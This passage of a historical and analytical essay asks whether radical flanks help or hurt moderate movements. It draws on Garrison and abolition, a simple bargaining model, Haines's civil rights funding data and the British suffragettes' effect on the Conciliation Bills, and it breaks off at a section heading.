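Garrison and his allies helped displace the older moderates. Most gradualist societies had disappeared by the end of the 1830s or soon after, although Wilentz shows that they were already failing when *The Liberator* appeared. Colonization lost support among reformers but not among politicians, and Lincoln still favored it. This counts as a negative radical flank effect only if the American Colonization Society belonged to the same movement. Garrison thought the Society served slavery, so he would have seen its losses as a victory over an opponent.

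The Liberty Party is the strongest case for the view that Garrison created a new moderate wing. Birney had been a leading immediatist, and the party drew its first organizers from the movement Garrison had helped to build. That fits the idea that radical groups train people who later found more moderate ones. Garrison may also have contributed by being hard to work with. Some links continued into later parties. Salmon Chase, an Ohio lawyer, moved from the Liberty Party to the Free Soilers and became a Republican governor.

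However, a few careers can't account for 40 percent of the vote. If the contrast with Garrison's demand had drawn Republican voters to a milder version of it, they would probably have wanted at least some of what he wanted, but many wanted something else. A review of several histories, again in The New York Review of Books, reports Eugene Berwanger's finding that 79.5 percent of voters in Illinois, Indiana, Oregon and Kansas supported keeping free Black people out. David Wilmot, who wrote the original proposal to ban slavery from land taken from Mexico, said he wanted to preserve that land for white labor. Garrison hated racial prejudice as much as slavery, and the reviewer concludes that the antislavery movement that succeeded was not his.

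*The Mass Politics of Antislavery* (*Catalyst*, 2019) finds a more radical impulse in the Republicans, but traces it to electoral politics. Republican speakers told farmers and wage workers that some 350,000 slaveholders controlled the government, held down wages and blocked free land in the West. In this view, they used antislavery language because voters already liked it. The essay still gives the agitators some credit. When the Black abolitionist Frederick Douglass toured Ohio in 1856, crowds welcomed him where people had thrown things at abolitionists ten years earlier, and he said of reformers, "They sow, and others reap."

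Historians have long argued about how much of this change to credit to Garrison. His best-known academic defender is Aileen Kraditor, whose *Means and Ends in American Abolitionism* (1969) covers 1834 to 1850. She conceded that he was neither typical nor easy to like, but found his thought consistent once one granted his principles. She read him as believing that slavery and racism ran through all of American society, so that a campaign for one reform would miss most of the problem. In her view, an agitator's job is to say what is desirable, even though a politician has to ask for what is possible. She also thought that later events partly vindicated him, because ending slavery did take a war and a drastic change to the Constitution. Manisha Sinha's *The Slave's Cause* (2016) treats his generation as a "second wave" that took many of its ideas and tactics from the first. It makes a good case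 that abolitionism was a long, continuous movement, which leaves less for Garrison to have started.

Although Dwight Dumond admired the abolitionists, he called Garrison "a man of distinctly narrow limitations" among the movement's giants. James Brewer Stewart (2000), in the *American National Biography*, writes that Garrison's positions in the 1840s and 1850s left him and his supporters "largely removed" from the political events that led to war. Wilentz goes further and calls Garrison's attacks on politics counterproductive by the 1850s. Garrison had long wanted the North to leave the Union, and in 1854 he publicly burned a copy of the Constitution, which he considered proslavery.

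Yet Wilentz also credits the young Garrison with a major contribution. In 1831, when the old societies were floundering, he argued more forcefully than anyone for turning abolition into a crusade for immediate emancipation. So even a critic finds him useful at the start and harmful later, which gives some support to the view that radicals help most early, at least in the organizational sense. The support is limited because Garrison was demanding much more when he burned the Constitution than when he started *The Liberator*, and his later failures may have come from those demands rather than from the timing.

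Mayer's reviewer offers a defense that would cover both periods. He thinks Northerners turned against slavery mostly because of how the South behaved, but that emancipation could almost certainly not have happened without people like Garrison. He argues that extremists set the outer limits of a debate, which gives less zealous people more room to act. This is plausible for Adams but harder to show for the Republicans, whose opponents attacked them by calling them abolitionists. According to Schwarz, Lincoln thought the word "an odious epithet". If the party had benefited from being compared with abolitionists, the label should have embarrassed it less.

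### The Southern reaction

Historians of the 1930s to the 1950s, whom Schwarz calls revisionists, made the more serious charge that Garrison and other abolitionists inflamed the South, destroyed any chance of compromise and so brought on the Civil War. If these historians were right, early radicalism did enormous harm that counting antislavery societies would not reveal.

The timing makes the charge look plausible. In August 1831, seven months after the first issue of the *Liberator*, Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia in which about sixty white people died. White Virginians killed many more Black people in retaliation. Many Southerners blamed Garrison for the revolt, and he wrote that he neither justified the rebels nor condemned them. The Virginia legislature then openly debated ending slavery, which was probably the closest the South came in these years to offering a chance to bargain.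 The debate ended without emancipation, and the economist Thomas Dew used the occasion to defend slavery as a positive good, whereas most earlier defenders had called it a necessary evil.

But Turner's revolt prompted both the debate and Dew's reply, and enslaved people had reason to rebel without *The Liberator*. Southern hostility was also older than the paper. Proslavery congressmen had reacted furiously to the polite petitions of the 1790s, and in 1825 a South Carolina planter published a warning about Northern antislavery fanatics. Georgia made it a capital crime to circulate writings meant to stir up insurrection after Walker's *Appeal* turned up in Savannah, before Garrison had an abolitionist paper of his own. Cotton was also making slaves more valuable, and by 1860 they were worth over three billion dollars to their owners. Garrison's language surely made Southern moderates' position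 more uncomfortable, but they were probably not close to achieving any reform that he could have prevented.

### Emancipation through war

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865, almost thirty-five years after the first issue of *The Liberator*. Almost any early agitator could claim some credit for a result that came so much later. How abolition came about also fits poorly with the usual accounts of flank effects, in which the authorities grant moderates some of their demands to avoid dealing with radicals.

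Emancipation came through war rather than a negotiation of that kind. More than one in three adult men in the North voted for Lincoln in 1860. Southern states began to secede within weeks, and the Republicans refused to keep them in the Union by compromising on slavery's future. Even so, Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no intention of interfering with slavery where it existed, and Congress passed nearly unanimous resolutions to the same effect three months into the war. Enslaved people started crossing Union lines in May 1861, the army sheltered them, and Congress soon ratified this. Lincoln announced emancipation as a war measure in September 1862, and nearly two hundred thousand former slaves served in the Union forces.

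Radicals may still have affected the outcome by helping to provoke secession. Southern leaders called the Republicans abolitionists and did not believe their assurances. If they were confusing a moderate party with its radical flank, then Garrison's reputation had spread to Lincoln, and this negative flank effect helped start the war that freed the slaves. *The Mass Politics of Antislavery* argues instead that slaveholders understood the party well. Republicans said openly that confining slavery to the existing slave states would eventually end it, and Douglass remarked in 1861 that the slaveholders understood their position "too well." On that reading, Southerners would have seen the Republicans as a threat even without Garrison. This second reading seems more convincing, given how often Republican leaders spoke of slavery's "ultimate extinction."

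The war also changed Garrison's place in the movement. In 1864 he supported Lincoln's renomination, which many other abolitionists fiercely opposed, and Lincoln invited him to the White House for a long talk. Officials who would once have avoided him now gladly paid their respects. He had given up his pacifism and his objection to politics, but he still wanted the emancipation he had demanded in 1831, which had become government policy.

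## The view that radicals help most late

On the late view, a radical flank helps only once there are moderates who can accept the concessions it wins. Radicals can frighten officials into considering concessions, but officials need someone to make them to and are unlikely to choose the people who caused the trouble. "Late" here refers mainly to bargaining, and to organization because a group needs officers and a program before anyone can bargain with it. Public attention matters less, as in the solvent example, where the health minister was ready to deal when hardly anyone had heard of the solvent.

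Devashree Gupta, a political scientist, made a version of this argument in 2002. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024) summarizes it as saying that a flank effect can occur only if the movement contains rival groups and outsiders recognize the difference between them. Whether the effect is then positive depends on how clearly the moderates set themselves apart, how vulnerable the target is, and how much it would lose by conceding. In Gupta's game, the moderates first choose whether to distance themselves from the radicals, and the target then chooses whether to concede. If the moderates have kept their distance and the target concedes, the moderates receive the gains. If the target refuses, a strong target represses the whole movement, while a weak one faces a movement that the radicals increasingly dominate.

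Moderates in the Texas women's movement, for example, gained openings to appeal to political elites by publicly separating themselves from radicals, according to research summarized in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* by Chenoweth and Schock.

### The bargain in numbers

A simple inequality captures the core of the argument. Let M be what the moderates' terms would cost the target, D what the conflict would cost if it went on, and s the share of that conflict that a settlement would end. The target settles when

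M < s × D

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the solvent manufacturer is deciding how to respond to the protesters at its gates. The medical charity wants it to phase the solvent out over ten years, which would cost $4 million. The protesters want it to stop at once, which would cost $20 million. Continued blockades would cost it $6 million.

| Case | Cheapest terms on offer | Conflict that settling would end | Result |
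|---|---|---|---|
| No moderate group exists | $20 million | All of it, worth $6 million | The company holds out |
| The charity exists, and settling calms the conflict | $4 million | 90 percent, worth $5.4 million | The company settles and saves $1.4 million |
| The charity exists, but the radicals continue whatever it agrees | $4 million | 25 percent, worth $1.5 million | The company holds out |

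The charity couldn't have won this alone either. If its reports and press releases cost the company only $1 million, the company would ignore them and keep the other $3 million. In the second case, each group supplies something the other lacks, so people who hold the late view think radicals without moderates mostly waste their effort.

In the first case, the company could announce a ten-year phase-out without the charity, and governments often pass mild reforms without a partner. But the announcement would calm the conflict only if people believed it, and they have little reason to trust a company that has been poisoning its customers' employees. The charity's endorsement makes the plan more credible, so it raises s.

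The third case is also less hopeless than it looks in the table. A settlement costs the company $4 million and the blockades cost it $6 million, so a settlement has to end at least two-thirds of the conflict to be worthwhile. If the blockades cost $20 million, ending a quarter of them would save $5 million, and the company would settle even if the radicals never went home. But with that much at stake, it might prefer to spend the money on guards and lawyers.

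M can also change. Rooney notes that a concession has indirect costs, since a target that backs a moderate group may lose the support of its own constituents. Suppose that giving in while protesters are at the gates made the company look weak and cost it another $2 million. The moderates' terms would then cost $6 million but save only $5.4 million, so the company would reject the deal in the second row even though settling would still calm nearly everyone.

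Moderates therefore have to stand apart from the radicals to be acceptable, but they are only worth making concessions to if they can quiet the radicals or draw away enough of their supporters. A charity that has denounced the protesters every week for a year may be acceptable but have no influence over them.

### A model of campaigns against firms

Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, built a formal model of a similar bargain and used an online experiment to estimate how people behave in it. The model has two activists, one confrontational and one cooperative, and two firms, one that cares only about profit and one that regulates itself to some extent. The confrontational activist threatens a campaign and chooses how aggressive to make it. The firms offer to work with the cooperative activist, and a firm that works with it avoids becoming the confrontational activist's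 target. Donors divide their money between the two activists.

The firms offered the cooperative activist more when the confrontational one could do more harm. This is a positive radical flank effect, and it fits the inequality, in which a larger D makes the moderates' terms more attractive. Both activists favored the self-regulating firm. The confrontational one threatened it with a milder campaign, and it offered less than the profit-maximizing firm did. Radicals who reward self-regulation in this way may give firms a reason to improve before anyone threatens them.

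The most surprising result is that donors moved money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one. They were taking advantage of the fact that the threat benefits the cooperative activist, who doesn't pay for it. They moved more when the activists cared about what they achieved together than when each cared only about what it achieved itself. A moderate group in this position could lose income because its radical flank was working, so measuring flank effects by counting donations could be misleading.

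In Baron and colleagues' model, working with the moderate protects the firm, so the model resembles the second row of the table. Radicals who attack a firm after it has settled are a different problem. The cooperative activist is also present from the start, so the model can show how a threat helps an existing moderate, but not how that compares with the value of a threat made before there is a moderate.

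Whoever is under pressure must also be free to make a deal. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, a study of opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019, finds that the radical flank effect was stronger, and outcomes for the business worse, when regulators had wide discretion. When they had little, the effect reversed and the business did better. A plausible reason is that officials with discretion can offer moderates a compromise, such as a license with stricter conditions, while officials bound by a fixed rule can't. If so, a movement with strong moderates and an alarmed opponent may still be too early to bargain, because the people it must bargain with can't offer a concession.

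### Haines's civil rights data

The main historical evidence for the late view comes from Haines, who studied the funding of the American civil rights movement as it moved from lawsuits to sit-ins and then to Black Power. The movement was already late by organizational stage, since the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) dated from 1909. It was becoming late in the bargaining sense, as Presidents Kennedy and Johnson brought its leaders into talks about legislation.

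Haines ranked seven organizations from most moderate to most radical. The last column below shows the first grants made in 1963 by the Council for United Civil Rights Leadership, a fund that white donors set up that summer. This column isn't part of Haines's data.

| Organization, most moderate first | What it was | Council grant, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| National Urban League | A social-service group that worked with employers | $125,000 |
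| NAACP | A membership organization that lobbied and sued | $125,000 |
| NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund | The NAACP's former legal arm, separate since 1957 | $100,000 |
| Southern Regional Council | An interracial research group in Atlanta | Not a member |
| Southern Christian Leadership Conference | Martin Luther King Jr.'s network of ministers | $50,000 |
| Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) | A direct-action group with pacifist origins | $100,000 |
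| Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) | Young organizers of sit-ins and voter registration | $15,000 |

Haines recorded each organization's "exogenous income", his term for money from outside. Morgan lists the sources as individuals, churches, labor unions, foundations, corporations, the government, and miscellaneous bodies such as fraternal groups. Haines reasoned that if militancy had provoked a white backlash, outside money for the moderates should have fallen as the radicals became more prominent.

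Instead, the moderates' outside income generally increased from 1957, and income for the movement as a whole grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell for SNCC and CORE, the two most radical groups. Haines concluded that the appearance of radical alternatives had led white donors to support organizations that many of them had once considered radical.

Haines's data had serious gaps, as he admitted. By Morgan's account, 46 percent of the income figures were estimated or missing, in many cases because King's organization and CORE would not release all their financial records. The records of the NAACP and other moderates were much more complete, so the rise in moderates' income, which is what matters for a flank effect, is fairly credible. Comparisons of how fast moderates and radicals gained or lost money are less reliable. Morgan also found it unclear how Haines had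 chosen the seven organizations, and she noted that he had no income figures for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although he credited both with making moderates more acceptable.

The Council shows what some of these donors wanted. Its founder, Stephen Currier, was a philanthropist whose wife had inherited part of the Mellon banking fortune. King's campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963 had made him the movement's best-known figure, and his organization looked likely to collect most of the new money. In June, Currier invited representatives of 96 corporations and foundations to a breakfast in New York, which raised $800,000. The donors wanted to stop the groups from competing for funds. They also wanted to give the heads of the NAACP and the Urban League a regular chance to influence the more aggressive groups, and to give SNCC a financial reason to act with more restraint.

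The grant sizes fit this purpose only roughly, since CORE received as much as the Legal Defense Fund. But SNCC received less than 3 percent of the money, and the Council announced that August's March on Washington would involve no civil disobedience. In terms of the inequality, the donors were paying moderates partly to increase s.

### Other explanations for the money

Moderates' income might have risen without any radicals. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* cites Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli's finding that foundations' giving to social movements had been growing steadily since the early 1950s, before the sit-ins. On this account, the moderates were well placed to benefit from that growth.

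Haines's figures contain a partial answer. A general increase in generosity, or in sympathy for Black Americans, should have helped all seven groups, yet SNCC and CORE lost income after 1965 while the moderates did well. Donors were evidently choosing between organizations. But they may have left SNCC and CORE for reasons that had little to do with how the two compared with the NAACP. Both groups turned toward Black Power in 1966 and became less welcoming to white supporters. If a donor then gave the same amount to the NAACP instead, the radicals did cause its gain, but the movement as a whole received no extra money.

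Decisions inside a few large foundations could also have produced much of the change. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of the Ford Foundation's domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970. Ford got new leadership during those years, and its program staff were pressing for more support for racial justice. Both could have happened without a radical flank. But Ford's staff and leaders were also reading about riots and Black Power, and the historian Karen Ferguson, quoted in Greater Diversity's *Funding a Social Movement*, thinks the liberal establishment wanted "to domesticate black power" in this period. If she is right, the change at Ford was partly how the flank effect happened, so it isn't a competing explanation. Minutes of the foundation's meetings would be better evidence on this than its grant totals.

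Opponents also deserve some of the credit. Many people donated after seeing the Birmingham police turn dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, and they may have been motivated more by opposition to segregationists than by support for moderates, much as Northerners had reacted against the gag rule.

Treating 1957 to 1970 as a single period is also a problem, because the radical end of the movement changed during those years. In 1963 it was still nonviolent, and a white donor might well have admired it. By 1968 it included armed groups and people who rejected integration. Funding rose in both periods, but donors may have given out of admiration in the first and fear in the second.

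### Money, laws and what moderates gave up

Chenoweth and Schock object that Haines measured the moderates' income and support rather than their results. They compare his findings with later work by Omar Wasow. Wasow found that voters in American counties near violent protests in the 1960s and 1970s became more likely to vote Republican, while nonviolent protest moved voters toward the Democrats.

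Besides money, Haines pointed to four laws that Congress passed during a racial crisis: the Civil Rights Act and the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, and the Voting Rights Act and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965. These laws largely met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, which suggests that officials choosing between moderate and radical demands took the moderate ones. This is close to what the inequality predicts.

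The dates rule out some radicals as a cause of the four laws. Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded the Black Panthers in October 1966, more than a year after the last of the laws passed. The Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. Neither can have helped to pass the laws, which is a problem for Rooney's thesis, because it explains the movement's success by comparing the NAACP with the Panthers. The pressure before August 1965 came mostly from sit-ins, Freedom Rides and marches, with the Black Muslims and some earlier rioting in the background. The legislative evidence is therefore much stronger for nonviolent disruption alongside established moderates than for armed militancy.

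The funding may also have weakened moderate groups or changed their priorities. In November 1963 Malcolm X accused Currier of using money to tame what had begun as a revolutionary march on Washington. Abrahamson (2016) writes in *Philanthropy and Social Movements* that Malcolm got several key facts wrong, but that his broader charge, that elite money weakens grassroots movements, is still a main theme of academic work on the subject. Megan Ming Francis gives an earlier, more specific example in *The Price of Civil Rights*. She argues that the NAACP shifted its focus from campaigning against lynching to education under the influence of its largest funder, the Garland Fund. People in the 1920s who worried most about lynching might have seen such a grant as a setback.

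### Wrecking a settlement that is already near

The main objection to the late view is that radicals could also do the most damage at the moment when they could help most. Once a target is about to accept the moderates' terms, more pressure achieves little. But it can make the target afraid of seeming to surrender, which raises M, or convince it that the moderates can't control anyone, which lowers s. It also gives opponents inside the government a reason to drop the bill, which they may have been looking for. Historians still argue over whether the suffragettes hurt the Conciliation Bills in this way. The bills would have given some British women the vote before the First World War.

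Defenders of the late view can reply that the threat of disruption matters more than the disruption itself. Radicals who stop during talks but could plausibly start again keep D high without lowering s. This is sound in theory, but it requires discipline that many radical groups lack, and radicals who think the settlement is bad would have to stay quiet while others sign it. They will sometimes be right about the settlement, because moderates who have waited thirty years for an invitation to negotiate may accept less than they could have got.

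South Africa offers some evidence that the same tactic works differently at different times. Chenoweth and Schock found that armed struggle had strong negative effects on the nonviolent campaign against apartheid between 1952 and 1961, but a mixture of positive and negative effects between 1983 and 1994. The government began to negotiate during the later period, but with the African National Congress, which had an armed wing and suspended its armed struggle in 1990. The government may have wanted a partner that could stop the fighting more than it wanted a respectable one. The two periods also differed in many ways besides the government's readiness to bargain, including sanctions and the end of the Cold War. *Waves of Contention*, by Robnett, Glasser and Trammell, disputes that radicals help moderates once a wave of protest has passed its peak.

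The best evidence of whether radicals helped or harmed a deal would be dated records of what the target was privately willing to concede, because a deal can follow or collapse after radical action for other reasons. If the minister's draft in March allowed the solvent for ten more years and the draft after the blockade allowed it for five, the protesters probably helped. If the March draft had enough votes to pass, but the legislators who supported it withdrew after the blockade and gave it as their reason in private letters, the protesters probably did harm. Public statements are much less reliable, because a politician who never wanted the ban would gladly blame the protesters for its failure.

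The order of events also needs checking, because radicals often escalate because they have heard that talks are failing. A historian who knows only that there was violence and that the bill failed could easily conclude that the violence caused the failure. Many bills with a friendly minister and an apparent majority fail anyway, so similar negotiations in which no radicals intervened would provide a baseline.

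## The British suffragettes, 1903 to 1918

Moderates had been campaigning for women's votes for nearly forty years when the British suffragettes appeared, so their history is a good test of the view that radicals help most late in a movement. It also allows a comparison of milder and more extreme methods. From 1905 to 1909 the suffragettes mostly heckled ministers, marched and went to prison. From 1912 to 1914 they smashed windows on a large scale, burned buildings and planted bombs. The country, the demand and most of the leaders stayed the same across these periods, although the state of the bargaining also changed.

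### An old movement with a majority it could not use

In 1866 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, presented a petition for women's suffrage with about 1,500 signatures. Sympathetic members introduced a series of bills over the following decades. In 1897 the regional suffrage societies combined to form the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS), which Millicent Fawcett led. It was a moderate organization that lobbied, petitioned and kept strictly to the law.

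Sandra Holton's *Feminism and Democracy* (1980) notes that a suffrage bill passed its second reading, the vote on a bill's principle, by a majority of 71 in 1897. Suffragists therefore had a majority in the House of Commons eight years before anyone went to prison for the cause. But a bill from an ordinary member had little hope of getting further unless the government gave it parliamentary time, and no government did.

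The NUWSS was also growing slowly before the militants arrived, from 15 societies in its first year to 26 in 1904–05. In March 1905 it held a London meeting that drew 2,500 people. Before the 1906 general election it canvassed 395 candidates, of whom 249 supported its demand.

The radical flank clearly came late in the movement's organizational development. The bargaining stage is harder to classify, because ordinary MPs were willing to vote for a suffrage bill but the ministers who controlled the parliamentary timetable would not let it through. Public attention was low for such an old cause, and the militants' first aim was to raise it.

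### From heckling to arson

Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) in Manchester in 1903 as a pressure group within a small socialist party. In October 1905 her daughter Christabel and Annie Kenney, a mill worker, heckled the Liberal politician Sir Edward Grey at a public meeting and deliberately got themselves arrested. Christabel said her main purpose was publicity.

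Once the Liberals were in power, the WSPU opposed every Liberal candidate at by-elections, even those who favored votes for women. It argued that the government was the obstacle, so individual members' opinions mattered little. The NUWSS kept supporting whichever candidate most favored votes for women, usually a Liberal. Holton thinks this difference divided the two organizations more than the heckling did.

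Suffragettes started throwing stones in 1908, after an enormous demonstration in Hyde Park drew no response from the government. Ordinary members did so without orders, partly because breaking a window brought a quick arrest and spared them a long struggle with the police. The leaders later made it a policy. In 1909 suffragette prisoners began hunger strikes, and the government responded by force-feeding them. The first period was no longer entirely peaceful by its end, although the damage was still mostly symbolic. The WSPU then observed a truce for most of 1910 and 1911, while Parliament considered a compromise. The large-scale, secret destruction of property began in 1912.

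### How the moderates responded

In Gupta's model, moderates begin by deciding whether to distance themselves from the radicals. The NUWSS mostly chose not to at first. Some of its members wanted to condemn Christabel Pankhurst in 1905, but in January 1906 Fawcett wrote to the newspapers asking friends of women's suffrage not to denounce the hecklers. That autumn the police arrested Annie Cobden Sanderson, daughter of a famous Liberal statesman, and others at a WSPU demonstration. Fawcett defended the prisoners in *The Times*, and the NUWSS gave them a banquet at the Savoy Hotel on their release. Walter McLaren, a supporter of the older societies, thought the prisoners had done more by going to prison than "all the work of years".

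Many women belonged to both organizations, and in Edinburgh the branches were almost indistinguishable. Fawcett herself spoke from a WSPU platform in Glasgow in May 1908. By that summer, many people hoped the two wings would unite.

Stone-throwing ended this closeness. In November 1908 the NUWSS banned joint membership, and the next year it formally condemned the use of violence. Some of its local societies did not cooperate. Helena Dowson of the Nottingham society told Fawcett that if she published the condemnation, she would lose so many members that the society could not carry on. She also thought it unnecessary, because women whom militancy had first brought into the movement were gradually moving to constitutional work. Two members of her executive had recently left the WSPU. This is a small example of radicals recruiting people for moderate groups that already existed and could take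 them in.

The break was sharper in London, where the local society made new members pledge to oppose militant tactics. In the next three months it lost 133 members and gained 293.

### Members and money

Holton compiled figures for the NUWSS from its own reports and newspaper. The income figures cover only the central fund, because many local societies never sent in their accounts.

| Year | Societies | Members | Central income |
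|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 26 | No figure | £891 |
| 1907 | 32 | No figure | £1,470 |
| 1908 | 70 | No figure | £3,296 |
| 1909 | 130 | 13,161 | £3,385 |
| 1910 | 207 | 21,571 | £5,503 |
| 1911 | 311 | 30,408 | £5,734 |
| 1912 | 411 | 42,438 | £10,486 |
| 1913 | 478 | 52,336 | £18,886 |
| 1914 | 496 | 54,592 | No figure |

Fawcett reported in late 1906 that new members were "pouring into the societies", but the number of societies hardly changed until 1908. It then rose to four times its 1907 level within two years. Holton attributes much of this growth to the interest the WSPU had aroused. That seems right, since the NUWSS had grown much more slowly for eight years. But the NUWSS had also begun holding its own large marches, the first with more than three thousand women in February 1907, and it was hiring more organizers.

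Arson does not seem to have turned people against the whole movement. The NUWSS gained about 12,000 members in 1912, its largest increase in these years, and nearly 10,000 in 1913. Its growth rate fell from about 40 percent to 23 percent, which might reflect a backlash or the difficulty of growing as fast from a larger base. The 1914 figure is little help because war broke out that August.

The NUWSS's income is a less reliable sign of a flank effect than it looks. The NUWSS estimated its total income, including the local societies, at £21,000 in 1911 and £35,000 in 1912. Two large meetings raised £12,700 of the 1912 total, almost as much as the whole £14,000 increase. At these meetings the NUWSS copied the WSPU's method of calling for donations from the audience, with many gifts arranged beforehand. The Liberal minister Lloyd George spoke at the first, which was in February, about a week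 before the WSPU's big attack on London's shop windows. So the moderates gained partly by learning fundraising from the radicals. Holton also thinks some WSPU donors were switching to the NUWSS.

The WSPU had once been much richer than the NUWSS. It raised over £20,000 in the year to February 1909, when the NUWSS was raising £7,000 or £8,000. It could still collect large sums after 1909, but its recruitment appears to have declined. Membership now meant endorsing violence and perhaps going on hunger strike.

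Membership figures mostly reflect the choices of women who already wanted the vote. A woman who wanted it but was horrified by arson could join a non-militant suffrage organization. Women who opposed suffrage also organized. Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that in March 1909, before the worst of the violence, a member of Parliament presented a petition against women's suffrage from 243,852 women. The militants may have provoked some of this opposition, but the growing likelihood that women would win the vote may have provoked some too.

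### From the cause to the crime

The arrests of 1905 brought suffragists far more press coverage than usual. The coverage was often abusive, but people who read about a respectable woman in prison also learned why she was there.

In the later period, coverage was plentiful but less useful to the movement. The Open University's *Reflecting on the militant actions of the suffragettes* describes a steady flow of headlines up to 1914 about burned buildings, damaged museum pieces, bomb hoaxes and hunger strikes. It adds that this let the authorities treat women's suffrage as a question of public order and avoid the arguments for it. The coverage probably still kept the issue salient, but the movement no longer lacked public attention.

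By then the moderates could also make news themselves. In the summer of 1913 the NUWSS organised columns of women to walk to London from all over Britain for a rally in Hyde Park. Newspapers covered this "pilgrimage" enthusiastically. As the women neared London their meetings grew rowdier, and crowds badly injured some of the speakers. Some of these crowds probably mistook the marchers for suffragettes. The government seems to have distinguished between the two groups. Asquith, the prime minister and an opponent of women's suffrage, received a deputation of the marchers, who left more encouraged than they had expected.

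### Three Conciliation Bills

Before the war, the movement came closest to winning through a series of compromise measures. After the election of January 1910, members of all parties formed a Conciliation Committee and drafted a bill that supporters of different kinds of women's suffrage could accept. The committee's leading figures were Lord Lytton and the journalist Henry Brailsford. Lytton's sister and Brailsford's wife were militants who had gone to prison for the WSPU. In Hansard's *Parliamentary Franchise (Women) Bill* for 1910, one of the bill's sponsors proposed giving about a million women the vote "as an experiment".

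The WSPU suspended militancy to give the bill a chance, and Holton credits the truce with encouraging the Cabinet to negotiate with the committee. This fits the argument that radicals help most when they threaten disruption but hold it back during talks. But the WSPU was uneasy about the bill, and its leaders did not always know what Brailsford was negotiating.

The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1910) reports that the bill passed its second reading in July by 299 votes to 190. The House then voted by 320 to 175 against sending it to a small committee, where it could have made progress. A committee of the whole House needed time that the government would not provide, so this vote effectively killed the bill. Over a hundred members must have voted for the bill but not for sending it to the small committee.

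Brailsford explained this behavior to NUWSS members that September. He wrote that their lobbying left an MP "perfectly comfortable" once he had voted the right way in an academic debate. He had no reason to press the government for parliamentary time, because nobody would punish him if he didn't. Second-reading votes therefore overstate MPs' support.

In November 1910 Asquith announced another general election, which ended the session. About three hundred women marched to Parliament the same day, and police and bystanders beat and sexually assaulted many of them. The WSPU resumed its truce soon afterward. The second bill dropped a property qualification that critics disliked and had a title that allowed amendments, according to Hansard's *Women's Enfranchisement Bill*. In May 1911 the House voted 255 to 88 against an attempt to defeat the bill, as King Country Chronicle's *Female Suffrage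 Bill* (1911) reported. Asquith promised to make time for it later in that Parliament.

In November 1911 Asquith instead announced a government bill to give more men the vote, which the House could amend to include women. The WSPU regarded this as a trick. Two weeks later its members smashed windows in government offices and newspaper buildings, and on March 1, 1912, they attacked shops across central London. On March 28 the third Conciliation Bill lost by 208 votes to 222.

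The table below adds one earlier and one later bill from ordinary members.

| Second-reading vote | For | Against | Militancy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1908 | 271 | 92 | Heckling, marches and imprisonment |
| July 1910 | 299 | 190 | Truce |
| May 1911 | 255 | 88 | Truce |
| March 1912 | 208 | 222 | Mass window-breaking |
| May 1913 | 219 | 266 | Arson and bombs |

In 1908, after more than two years of heckling and arrests, the majority for women's suffrage was 179, much larger than in 1897. The early methods evidently hadn't driven MPs away, and both defeats came in the violent period.

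### Why the third bill failed

The 1911 and 1912 votes make an unusually good comparison because the same Parliament voted on the same bill ten months apart. Votes for the bill fell by 47 and votes against it rose by 134.

Many supporters blamed militancy for the change. The Conservative member who introduced the bill said, in Hansard's *Parliamentary Franchise (Women) Bill* for March 1912, that recent attacks had "dimmed and darkened" its prospects. Sir Alfred Mond, who seconded the bill, argued with members who had previously voted for women's suffrage but now meant to oppose it because of the disorder. When others denied that anyone held this view, Mond said he had seen letters, and another member named the President of the Board of Trade, Sydney Buxton, who did vote against the bill.

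So militancy gave at least some members a reason, or an excuse, to change sides. A Liberal who feared that propertied women would vote Conservative could oppose the Conciliation Bill and blame the window-breakers. He could still claim to be a suffragist, because the government's own bill was on its way, and he risked little by voting against a bill that was expected to stall anyway. The Dominion's *The Suffragist Setback* (1912) reported that most people had expected the Conciliation Bill to pass its second reading, but that nobody thought it would get any further while the government's bill was pending.

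The Spectator (1912) attributed the defeat to the Irish Nationalists, who wanted Home Rule, a parliament of their own in Dublin. By its count, 47 voted against the bill, none voted for it and ten abstained, including the Irish members of the Conciliation Committee. The Nationalists feared that a long fight over suffrage would use up the time they needed for Home Rule, or break up the divided Cabinet that had promised it. Press Association's *Women's Franchise*, a news cable sent the next morning, counted 41 Nationalist votes against and reported that Liberal supporters of the bill bitterly resented them.

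On either count, these votes were enough to decide the result. If the 47 Nationalists had stayed away, the bill would have passed by 208 to 175. But their votes don't explain why the result was so close. Even without them, the majority would have been only 33, compared with 167 the year before. At least 87 of the additional votes against the bill came from other members.

These additional opponents need not all have been former supporters. Only 343 members voted in 1911, when the bill had no immediate chance of becoming law, and many opponents may not have bothered to attend. In 1910, when 489 members voted, 190 were opposed, more than the 175 opponents in 1912 excluding the Nationalists. By that comparison, the bill's problem in 1912 was that it had too few supporters, 91 fewer than in 1910. Some of the missing supporters were Irish, and an election had replaced some members. About a dozen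 Labour members, whose party backed the bill, were away because of a national coal strike, but their votes alone would not quite have overturned the majority of fourteen against it.

The WSPU blamed Asquith, and pointed out that the bill would have passed if eight members of his government had voted the other way. He was also partly responsible for the other causes of its defeat, because his November announcement had made the bill look unnecessary and Irish MPs were protecting his government. The announcement came before the window-breaking, so the militants could not have caused him to change his offer. They returned to violence because he had changed it.

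The margin was so small that several of these causes could each have defeated the bill. Militancy probably lost it some votes, and losing eight would have been enough. However, Irish MPs would have had the same motive to block the bill at its later stages, so a narrow win in March might not have led to a law.

### The Speaker's ruling and the pact with Labour

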